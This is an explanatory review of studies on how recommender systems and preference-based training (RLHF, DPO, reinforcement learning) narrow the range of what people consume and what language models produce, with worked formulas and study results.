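Other experiments have had mixed results on whether personalization narrows each person's range. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a news website by Claussen and colleagues, in which personalization also reduced individual range, even in parts of the site that were not personalized. In another 2019 experiment, by Lee and Hosanagar, adding a recommender left each shopper's range about the same or slightly wider, while concentration across shoppers rose. Different comparison groups may explain part of the difference. A list of general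 bestsellers, like the one the comparison group saw in the Spotify experiment, already mixes several categories, whereas shoppers with no recommender have to find everything themselves.

### Concentration across users

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start. The other received every improvement Netflix released during the period, such as new model designs and different weights for plays and ratings. The experiment compares a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it cannot show what would happen without a recommender.

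The improvements moved both recommendations and plays away from the most-played 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones. The share going to the least-played half hardly changed. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each title's share and adding up the results. This sum fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. The effective number of titles, in the version Hou and Tang used for language models' puzzle answers, is one divided by the sum, so it rose by about 6% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays.

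Aridor and colleagues attribute this to how recommenders handle uncertainty. When a system has little evidence that a viewer would enjoy a lesser-known film, it recommends a hit instead. A better algorithm needs less evidence, so it can recommend the lesser-known film to the right people. Very obscure titles have so few viewers that even a good algorithm has little evidence about them. The explanation fits the 0.37% rise in viewing hours, since people would probably have watched less if Netflix had replaced hits with films they didn't want.

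Personalization had a similar effect on Spotify, where it spread plays more evenly across the 1,000 most popular podcasts. Both results contrast with Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, in which all three algorithms drifted towards popular films as they learned from their own recommendations. But they don't refute it, because Mansoury and colleagues didn't change the algorithms themselves as the data changed, whereas Netflix's engineers kept improving theirs. Both Netflix groups could have had a feedback loop that favoured hits, with the improvements partly offsetting it in one group.

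All the researchers worked at Netflix during the project, which gave them data outsiders rarely get. But Netflix benefits from the conclusion that better recommendations spread viewing more widely.

The study does not measure how varied each subscriber's viewing is. Subscribers with the improved recommender played 1.2% more distinct titles, but someone who follows six murder series and adds a seventh has played more titles without broadening their tastes. Viewing can also become more varied across the whole audience while each person's range shrinks, as happened with listening on Spotify.

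### Attitudes

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, that tested whether slanted recommendations change political opinions. The experiments used a website that looked like YouTube and was filled with real YouTube videos. In three of them, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then picked each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Some participants got recommendations that mostly took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory by showing people a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so.

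Slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched but had little effect on their opinions. *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, by the University of Pennsylvania's CSSLab, which took part in the research, mentions one exception, a slight shift to the right among conservatives. Participants also tended to choose videos that matched their existing views, whichever recommendations they saw.

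The average session lasted 23 minutes, so the experiments are good evidence that one session of slanted videos doesn't radicalize most viewers, but much weaker evidence about years of use. Liu and colleagues accept this, and add that they can't rule out effects on a small, susceptible group. They still argue that the burden of proof now falls on those who claim that algorithms polarize people. That is reasonable for the claim that YouTube radicalizes its users on a large scale, but less so for claims of slow drift, which their experiments had almost no chance of detecting.

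A week of altered feeds did change how people felt about the opposing party. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer before the 2024 election, who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

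Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. The true effects could plausibly be close to zero or twice these estimates. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

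This experiment concerns the content of a feed more than personalization. Someone might see less hostility and still read only about politics. The extension also broke the usual feedback loop between clicks and ranking, because it reordered posts by a fixed rule regardless of what the participant had clicked on.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment, described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Party loyalty and hostility between the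 parties did not detectably change.

Moving users the other way, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists and the chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as the algorithm's influence continuing after it was switched off. By following an account, users changed what they saw later, which is one link in a preference amplification loop.

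The same asymmetry may explain some earlier null results. During the 2020 US election, researchers switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no effect on their political attitudes. Those users had already spent years with the algorithm. If its effects persist in the accounts people follow, switching it off is a poor way to measure them.

X's algorithm could make every user slightly more conservative without reducing the number of issues each of them cares about. None of these three studies measured that number, so they provide little direct evidence on breadth of values.

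### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users tried to get people to bed earlier, but its campaign had the opposite effect (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*). The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 and used short, friendly videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

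The platform delivered these reminders through its ordinary recommender, which scores every candidate video for each user and shows those with the highest scores. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to the reminders' scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user sees in a day.

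Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the group with the bonus had 14.75% more late-night use and 2.18% more total use. These averages include people who never received a reminder. Only 18.5% of the group with the bonus received one, compared with 2.3% of the other users. Among people who received a reminder only because of the bonus, the estimated increase in late-night use equalled 93% of the average user's late-night use. This percentage overstates the change relative to their own habits, because people who open the app at 3 a.m. presumably already used it more at night than the average user.

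Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, then returned to normal. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender's estimate of how much some users liked celebrity videos was too low. It rarely showed them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The bonus put a celebrity video in front of them that told people to put down their phones, and many watched it. The recommender used the views as new evidence about their tastes, without taking the message into account, and after the campaign it offered them more videos of related kinds.

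Several findings support this explanation. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up 3.9% more of the recommendations than for other users and anime 2.5% more, while books took up 2.4% less and cars 1.8% less. The categories that gained tended to be ones that fans of celebrity videos already watched. In nearly every category, users also became more likely to watch what the system showed them, as expected if it had become better at choosing for them. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the campaign's change to the video feed did not affect, stayed the same.

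Luo and colleagues found no clear sign that people became especially willing to watch videos close to celebrity entertainment, as they should have if the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrity content. They can't rule out another explanation, that a friendly message from a star made people like the platform more in general.

Other details fit less well. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, far less than games. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had the most left to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Nobody observed the recommender updating its estimates of users' preferences, so the mechanism remains a plausible inference from what it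 showed them.

The reminder was meant to restrain the recommender, but it failed because the platform delivered it through the recommender, which then trained on people's responses. A plain notice outside the video feed would have given the recommender much less to learn from. Designers who insert unfamiliar videos to broaden what people watch face a similar risk, because the recommender will learn which of those videos keep people watching and may drop the rest.

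But the increase in use faded over the following weeks, and the content changed little, with games rising from about 3.9% of recommendations to 4.1%, so this was not runaway amplification. If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender detected an interest that people already had, so their tastes need not have changed. Detecting it could even have made some feeds broader.

### Slow drift

None of these experiments changed people's recommendations for more than 60 days, whereas the models of preference amplification describe changes over hundreds or thousands of rounds. Suppose a recommender lowers the entropy of someone's listening by 0.5% a week. After two weeks the fall is 1%, which is within the Spotify study's margin of error. After five years it is 73%, enough to take a listener from 1.9 effective categories to 1.2. The Spotify study could not have distinguished this recommender from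 one whose effect stopped after the second week.

Platforms' records cover longer periods than experiments do, but causes are harder to identify from them. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2020 study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues, who found that people listened more widely when they chose music themselves than when the algorithm chose it. People who broadened their listening over time did so by relying less on the algorithm. The algorithm may have kept their listening narrow, or people who develop wider interests may stop needing it. Anderson and colleagues also found that people with broader listening were less likely to leave Spotify. If narrow listening drives customers away, the company has a commercial reason to prevent it. That incentive would act as a restoring force, which most of the models leave out.

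In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) concluded that the feedback loop makes each shopper's purchases more diverse. Four months later, largely the same team revised that conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026).

The newer study starts from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, and simulates two more years. Each time a simulated user picks something, they follow the recommender with a fixed probability and otherwise choose for themselves. The recommender retrains every month on the results. The team tried eight recommenders and five probabilities, from 0 to 100%.

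At the end of the two years, music listeners who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly than those who relied on them less. Amazon customers showed the same pattern, but it was weaker and less consistent. Over time, however, users' consumption became steadily less even at every level of reliance on recommendations, so the researchers call the gain in diversity illusory.

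The steady decline also occurred when the probability of following a recommendation was zero, so it is not good evidence that recommenders narrow people's range. Even without a recommender, the simulated users' past choices fed into their later ones. When they chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from the items they had bought or played most, 40% from general bestsellers and only 20% from items they had never tried.

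The measure may also create some of the decline. Barlacchi and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a user has consumed each item in their history equally often and approaches 1 when a single item dominates. A listener whose tastes never change might play one favourite band half the time. After two songs by two different bands, their history is perfectly even, but it becomes less even as plays of the favourite add up. The Gini coefficient also ignores the number of items, so a person who divides their time equally between two bands gets the same score as one who divides it equally among 200. The effective number would be 2 for the first person and 200 for the second.

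Recommendations had a clearer effect on concentration across users. In the Amazon simulation, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient for all purchases from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everybody always did. Concentration grew more slowly as the simulation went on, and Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that it was approaching a limit. But the Gini coefficient can't go above 1, so it would also level off if a few products were coming to account for almost all purchases.

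## Training on human preferences, 2017 to 2026: why a small majority becomes near-unanimity

Chatbots learn partly from which of two answers people prefer, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that human comparisons could teach simulated robots and game-playing programs, and OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to turn a language model into an assistant. RLHF can turn a slight preference among raters into an answer that the model gives almost every time, which narrows the model's outputs but not necessarily its values.

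### From comparisons to a trained model

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. First, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.

Second, developers train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score. They fit the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts how people choose between them:

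share preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the rule predicts an even split. If A's score is 1 higher, it predicts that 73% will prefer A. The gap in scores can also be calculated from the observed preferences, as ln(share preferring A / share preferring B).

Third, developers train the language model to maximize

average reward − penalty weight × KL divergence from the anchor

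The KL divergence from the anchor, usually the model before this step, is the average of ln(new probability / anchor's probability) over the new model's answers. Without the penalty, the model would maximize its score by always giving the highest-scoring answer, even if it was gibberish that the reward model had scored highly by mistake. Many papers call the penalty weight β, but *What Is Lost in Post-Training* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses β for one divided by the penalty weight, so a high β in that paper means a weak penalty.

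At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires reward − penalty weight × ln(new probability / anchor's probability) to be the same for every answer, which gives

new probability ∝ anchor's probability × exp(reward / penalty weight)

### From 60% to 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the anchor gives each half the time. The reward gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.405. At a penalty weight of 1, the odds of A over B are exp(0.405), or 1.5 to 1, so the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the gap counts ten times as much, so the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98.3% of the time. The effective number of answers is 1.96 at a penalty weight of 1 and 1.09 at 0.1.

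Even a tiny majority can take over if the penalty is weak enough:

| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.1 | Penalty weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues proved that, with two possible answers, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the anchor's probability times p^(1/penalty weight), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. They put the usual penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. The result also holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model.

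An anchor that favours the minority's answer offers limited protection. If the anchor gives A only 20% of the time, a model trained at a penalty weight of 0.1 still gives A 94% of the time.

Whether this does harm depends on why the raters disagreed. All of them may find the two answers nearly equal and pick A slightly more often, or 60% may firmly want A while 40% firmly want B. The reward model gives A and B the same difference in score in both cases. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this was probably random error. Users want near-unanimity when the question is when a war ended and 40% of raters were careless, but when the question is how best to reduce income inequality, it leaves out views that many people hold.

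The KL penalty both encourages varied output and keeps the output close to the anchor's. Slocum and colleagues propose weighting these two effects separately. With an anchor that favours neither answer, a weight of 1 on variety would reproduce the raters' 60/40 split, but quality suffered when they weighted variety too heavily, and a moderate setting worked best. On hard grade-school maths problems, with 128 attempts at each, their method beat ordinary DPO by 10%, probably because its attempts covered more approaches. Ordinary DPO did better on easier problems. Dierking and colleagues instead maximize reward while staying close to a mix of perspectives that developers specify, so someone still has to decide how often each perspective should appear.

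### Narrow by design

The narrowing might look like a sign of poor training, but a perfectly trained model would often be just as narrow. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show this by comparing any two answers at the optimum:

ln(new odds of A over B) = ln(anchor's odds) + reward gap / penalty weight

If the anchor gives two answers equally often, a small difference in reward can lead the trained model to give one of them almost every time. At a penalty weight of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10^43 times as likely as the other.

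If two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero and the odds between them stay the same as in the anchor, whatever the penalty weight. This matters in training on maths problems, where developers usually give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. If the anchor produces one correct solution 19 times as often as another, the optimal trained model does too, and weakening the penalty does not change that ratio.

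When two answers differ in both their rewards and their probabilities under the anchor, the penalty weight determines which one becomes more likely. In one example, the better answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0.75, but the other is about 6.7 times as likely under the anchor. Training makes the two equally likely at a penalty weight of about 0.13. The better answer is more likely at any lower weight, and at 0.01 it gets almost all the probability.

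*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) focuses instead on the form of the penalty. KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual version averages over the new model's answers, while other versions put more weight on covering all the answers the anchor gives. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the version that averages over the anchor's answers and found that it didn't reliably preserve variety either. Equally rewarded answers still keep the anchor's odds under that version, so switching to it can't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

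Their remedy is for developers to set a quality threshold and adjust the reward for each answer above it to exactly cancel the advantage that more common answers get from the anchor. At the optimum, all answers above the threshold are equally likely. The drawback is that an answer just above the threshold becomes as likely as the best one.

In one test, a small language model was trained to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended with the model producing only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. With adjusted rewards, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The results on open-ended creative questions were less clear. The average number of distinct answers was about 3.9 with ordinary training and between 4.1 and 4.6 with adjusted rewards, but a measure of how much the answers differed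 in meaning stayed below its level before training.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Rewards can also favour common answers because raters prefer them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and links it to psychological findings that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. The reward model learns this preference along with the raters' judgments of quality, so it scores an answer more highly if the anchor was already likely to give it.

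To measure the bias toward typical answers, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a base model, one trained only to predict text, assigned to it. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one about 54–62% of the time.

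Some of this may be good judgment, since a typical answer may also be clearer, and a correctness rating would not measure clarity. One of the four other datasets used GPT-4's judgments instead of people's.

If the reward includes a bias weight times ln(anchor's probability), the optimum for equally good answers becomes

new probability ∝ (anchor's probability)^(1 + bias weight / penalty weight)

Zhang and colleagues estimated the bias weight at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Suppose two one-word answers are equally good, and the anchor produces the more typical one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With a bias weight of 0.57 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the more typical answer's share rises to 94%. Without the bias, it would stay at 60%.

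The effect on longer answers is harder to judge. The estimates use the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, the same bias would make the exponent only about 1.06, but long answers also differ in probability far more than single words do.

One remedy, called verbalized sampling, is to change the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A preference-trained model tends to give the most typical reply, which is the most typical joke when the request is for one joke, and a range of jokes when the request is for a distribution. On creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary prompt. One preference-trained model's poems kept about 67% of the base model's variety with this method,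 compared with 24% under an ordinary prompt.

Sometimes most of the gain in variety from verbalized sampling comes from asking for several answers at once. On a scale of 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for ordinary prompts, 2.93 for requests for a list, and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. For stories, asking for a list barely helped (2.76, against 2.74 for ordinary prompts), while verbalized sampling scored 3.06. Verbalized sampling uses more computing power for each request, and smaller models sometimes write worse when they also have to estimate probabilities.

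These gains suggest that many of the alternatives survive training, as they did in Hou and Tang's logic puzzles, but models are bad at picking among them at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to choose evenly among several options, they gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the favourite was more than a million times as likely as the alternative, a gap too large for users to close with the model's randomness setting. A user who wants a fair draw is therefore better off having the model describe the options and letting an ordinary program pick one.

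### Equally good answers

In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, nearly every ordinary run ended with a single answer, although in theory equally rewarded answers should keep the anchor's odds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers a possible explanation based on what happens during training.

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes expected return, which is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward. The model calculates these probabilities from an underlying score for each answer. In an idealized version of training without a KL penalty, each score changes at the rate

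current probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose A and B are both correct, with a reward of 1, and C is wrong, with a reward of 0. The model starts by giving A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, so the average reward is 0.8. A's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10, and B's at 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06. A's lead over B grows, although they are equally good, because the model already gives A more often. By the time C has fallen to 1%, the model gives A about 78% of the time and B 21%. When C reaches 0.1%, A is at about 90%.

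This is preference amplification, because each increase in A's share makes its next update larger relative to B's. It favours answers that are easy to reach as well as answers that are good. Sinha and colleagues trained an agent on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one with 35 routes to it and the other with 7. The agent found both early on but ended up going almost exclusively to the one with 35 routes.

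The loop does not operate when all rewards are equal, contrary to their claim. By their own equation, nothing changes then, because no answer is better than average. The loop needs some worse answers, which are usually plentiful early in training. Collapse is also not inevitable under a KL penalty, which pulls the odds between equally good answers back towards the anchor's. But the pull on each answer is also multiplied by its current probability, so an answer that has become rare recovers slowly. At a low penalty weight, training may end long before that answer recovers, which could explain the runs that produced only 1s.

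Sinha and colleagues correct the problem by dividing each answer's reward by its current probability. Each score then changes at the rate

reward − current probability × sum of all rewards

In the example, the rewards sum to 2. A's score doesn't change at first (1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0), while B's rises at a rate of 0.4 and C's falls at the same rate. Training settles when A and B each have a share of one half. This is a restoring force because an answer's growth slows as its share increases and reverses if the share gets too large.

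Researchers tested the correction on puzzles with many valid solutions, training a language model with and without it. With the correction, the share of valid solutions the model found rose from 16% to 44% for diagrams of cause and effect, from 32% to 90% for block structures and from 9.5% to 61% for logical formulas.

The correction would be harder to use for conversation. Sinha and colleagues estimate each answer's probability by counting repeats in a small group of samples, but two essays are almost never identical, so someone would have to decide which ones count as the same answer. The correction also makes each answer's final share proportional to its reward, so the shares depend on where the reward scale puts zero. Adding 1 to every reward in the example leaves the gaps unchanged but raises the wrong answer's final share from zero to 20%. A reward model trained on comparisons learns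 only the gaps between rewards, so its zero point is arbitrary.

### How much the anchor protects

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the anchor might give keeps some probability. In the 60/40 example with a penalty weight of 0.01, the minority's answer keeps a probability of about 2 in a billion billion, so no user would ever see it.

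A KL penalty pulls the model back towards its anchor, but the pull grows only with the logarithm of the odds. When the penalty weight is low, the odds have to change a great deal before the pull balances even a small reward gap. The penalty limits how far the model departs from its anchor, but doesn't by itself keep the model's outputs broad.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this either, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. More raters would give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but the optimum at a penalty weight of 0.1 would still be 98.3%. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, so if 60% of the examples give answer A, the ideal model gives answer A 60% of the time. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small language models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the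 models started with about a third to two-thirds as many effective answers as the survey respondents, and with enough examples all four came close to the human level.

The anchor also has to stay fixed to prevent runaway amplification. If the anchor and rewards are both fixed, RLHF can amplify a preference greatly, but only up to a definite optimum. Suppose instead that developers use each trained model as the anchor for the next round, always with a penalty weight of 1, and that 60% of raters still prefer A. Each round multiplies the odds of A by 1.5. The model gives A 60% of the time after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three. After ten rounds it gives A 98.3% of the time, the same as after a single round at a penalty weight of 0.1, and further rounds bring it closer to 100%.

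## Training on human preferences, 2022 to 2026: how much variety is lost, and where

The formulas for RLHF predict that a model's outputs will narrow, but not how much variety a real model loses or which stage of training removes it. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers, then train it on people's preferences, and often finish with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Users who noticed the narrowing in an OpenAI model in 2022 blamed RLHF, which OpenAI had not used on that model.

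### A favourite random number

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When the prompt asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. But text-davinci-002 could still produce a fairly even spread. When the prompt imitated a Python programming session, its numbers were more evenly distributed than davinci's.

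Whole answers became less varied too. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there was no one answer and that people must decide for themselves. Even when Conjecture edited one reply partway through to add that some people "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the model finished with exactly the same sentence as before. Raising the temperature, which makes word choices more random, to 1.4 hardly changed the answers, and at 1.9 they soon turned into gibberish.

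The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* then reported that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by another method. A reader explained in the comments that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on answers written by people and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Those model answers came from a mixture of earlier models, so if some of these had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could still have learned their tendencies. Other developers' models can pick up such tendencies in the same way, since many of them are trained on ChatGPT's outputs, according to *Generative AI mode collapse*.

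A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not show the preference for 97. Across several prompts, the base model, davinci, was not consistently more varied than the two trained models. The original post had also described a story in which a chatbot's lawyer kept walking out. Davinci produced a similar pattern, with somebody leaving in six of ten attempts.

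Readers objected that the follow-up measured the wrong thing. It measured how uncertain a model was about its next word, but a model can phrase each sentence in many ways and still always reach the same outcome. They cited a model that OpenAI had trained too hard to sound positive, whose stories all ended at a wedding party even though their wording might have varied. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) later measured the two kinds of variety separately and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected them differently.

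### Thirteen versions of one model

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made a more systematic comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They generated 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, using 7-billion-parameter models trained either to summarize Reddit posts or to follow instructions. RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input than models given only supervised fine-tuning, but their outputs for the same input were less varied. On some measures, even their outputs for different inputs were more alike. The penalty weight was 0.05, which in the two-answer formula raises the raters' odds to the 20th power, so a loss of variety is unsurprising. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the study found this loss in summarization but no meaningful difference in instruction following.

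Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF models with the supervised models those models were trained from, so their result doesn't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared every stage with the base model. They could do this because the developers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, released a copy of the model after each stage of training.

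Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 copies, all with 7 billion parameters:

- the base model
- three copies from a "reasoning" line, which learns to write out its working before it answers
- three from an "instruction" line, which answers directly
- six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning

They gave each copy 15 tasks, including maths, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions, and collected 16 answers to every prompt. They compared only the final answers, leaving out the reasoning models' working.

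The main measure of variety uses another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then takes the average distance between the lists. The table shows how each stage changed this measure, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
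| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

For the reasoning line, nearly all the loss of variety came before any training on preferences. Its supervised stage used about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Amplification isn't needed to explain the loss, because if both models usually solve a problem the same way, a model that imitates them perfectly will too.

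The instruction line's 38% loss reflects a partial recovery. Its supervised stage started from the reasoning line's fine-tuned model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, and retraining on data from a wider range of sources reduced that loss to 38%. This fits the idea that fresh data can restore breadth, though the new data also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the written reasoning. Preference optimization, here by DPO, then removed most of the variety that retraining had restored. It reduced variety much less in the reasoning line, probably because so little remained.

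The models trained with reinforcement learning alone may have kept 93% of the base model's variety largely because training changed them so little. They got 50–61% of a set of grade-school maths problems right, compared with about 56% for the base model, 80% for the finished instruction model and 93% for the finished reasoning model. The loss of variety also depended on the reward. Models rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

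Variety rose slightly during reinforcement learning in the reasoning line, even though none of that training used a KL penalty. A model therefore doesn't always need the penalty to avoid collapse. In this case, the penalty might even have kept the model close to the narrow habits it had learned from its two teachers.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering reduced variety, by having the reasoning models answer without it. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32% on the tasks with checkable answers, but variety hardly recovered, so the narrowing seems to come from what the models learned during training. However, the study compares models built by others, and nobody varied the training data while holding everything else fixed.

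### The same story in different words

The reasoning model's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's, but more alike in meaning. A measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the reasoning model, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting different words and phrases would therefore have missed most of the loss of variety.

Karouzos and colleagues also used the Vendi Score, an effective number that discounts similar answers. Chess, draughts and Go would score lower than chess, gardening and choral singing. For two answers with similarity s, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the score replaces the shares in the entropy formula with (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated answers count as 2, two identical ones as 1, and two with a similarity of 0.8 as about 1.4.

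By this measure, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct ones on average, and 16 from the finished models to about 1.8. For stories, the number fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Yet a language model acting as judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge may share human raters' taste for typical text, or the base model's stories may simply have been bad. A reader who wants one good story benefits from this training, and the loss of variety appears only when someone asks for more than one.

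### Wrong answers and right answers

Training can reduce variety simply by removing errors, since a base model that gets a sum wrong in seven different ways has more varied answers than a model that gets it right every time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice on the six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. The drop in variety that remains among correct answers is genuine narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

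Suppose variety falls from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers, and from 0.20 to 0.08 among correct ones. The two falls are 0.20 and 0.12, so 60% of the loss is genuine narrowing. The actual share differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | Share of the loss that was genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions | 83% |
| Maths (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| Basic Python programs | 38% |
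| Completing Python functions | under 10% |

The low figures for programming may understate the loss of variety, because the measure of meaning was designed for ordinary prose. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the programs instead, they found that the reasoning model's correct solutions were noticeably alike.

Narrowing among correct answers can still reduce the benefit of voting, a common way to improve accuracy in which a model tries a problem 16 times and submits its most frequent answer. On the grade-school maths problems, voting raised the base model's score by 24% and the reasoning model's by only 0.4%. Much of that gap arises because the reasoning model already got 93% right and had little room to improve. But on algebra problems, Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that both got about 49% right. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers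 gained 15% from voting, and the other gained 7%. On questions designed to tempt a model into a popular misconception, voting made every model worse, since the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

### Similar answers and narrow values

Some of the largest losses came on questions where people reasonably disagree. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the reasoning line lost 78% of the base model's variety. The measure can't show whether the model had come to hold a single point of view, because it may treat opposing answers as nearly the same when they are very close in subject and wording, such as "Dogs make better pets than cats" and "Cats make better pets than dogs."

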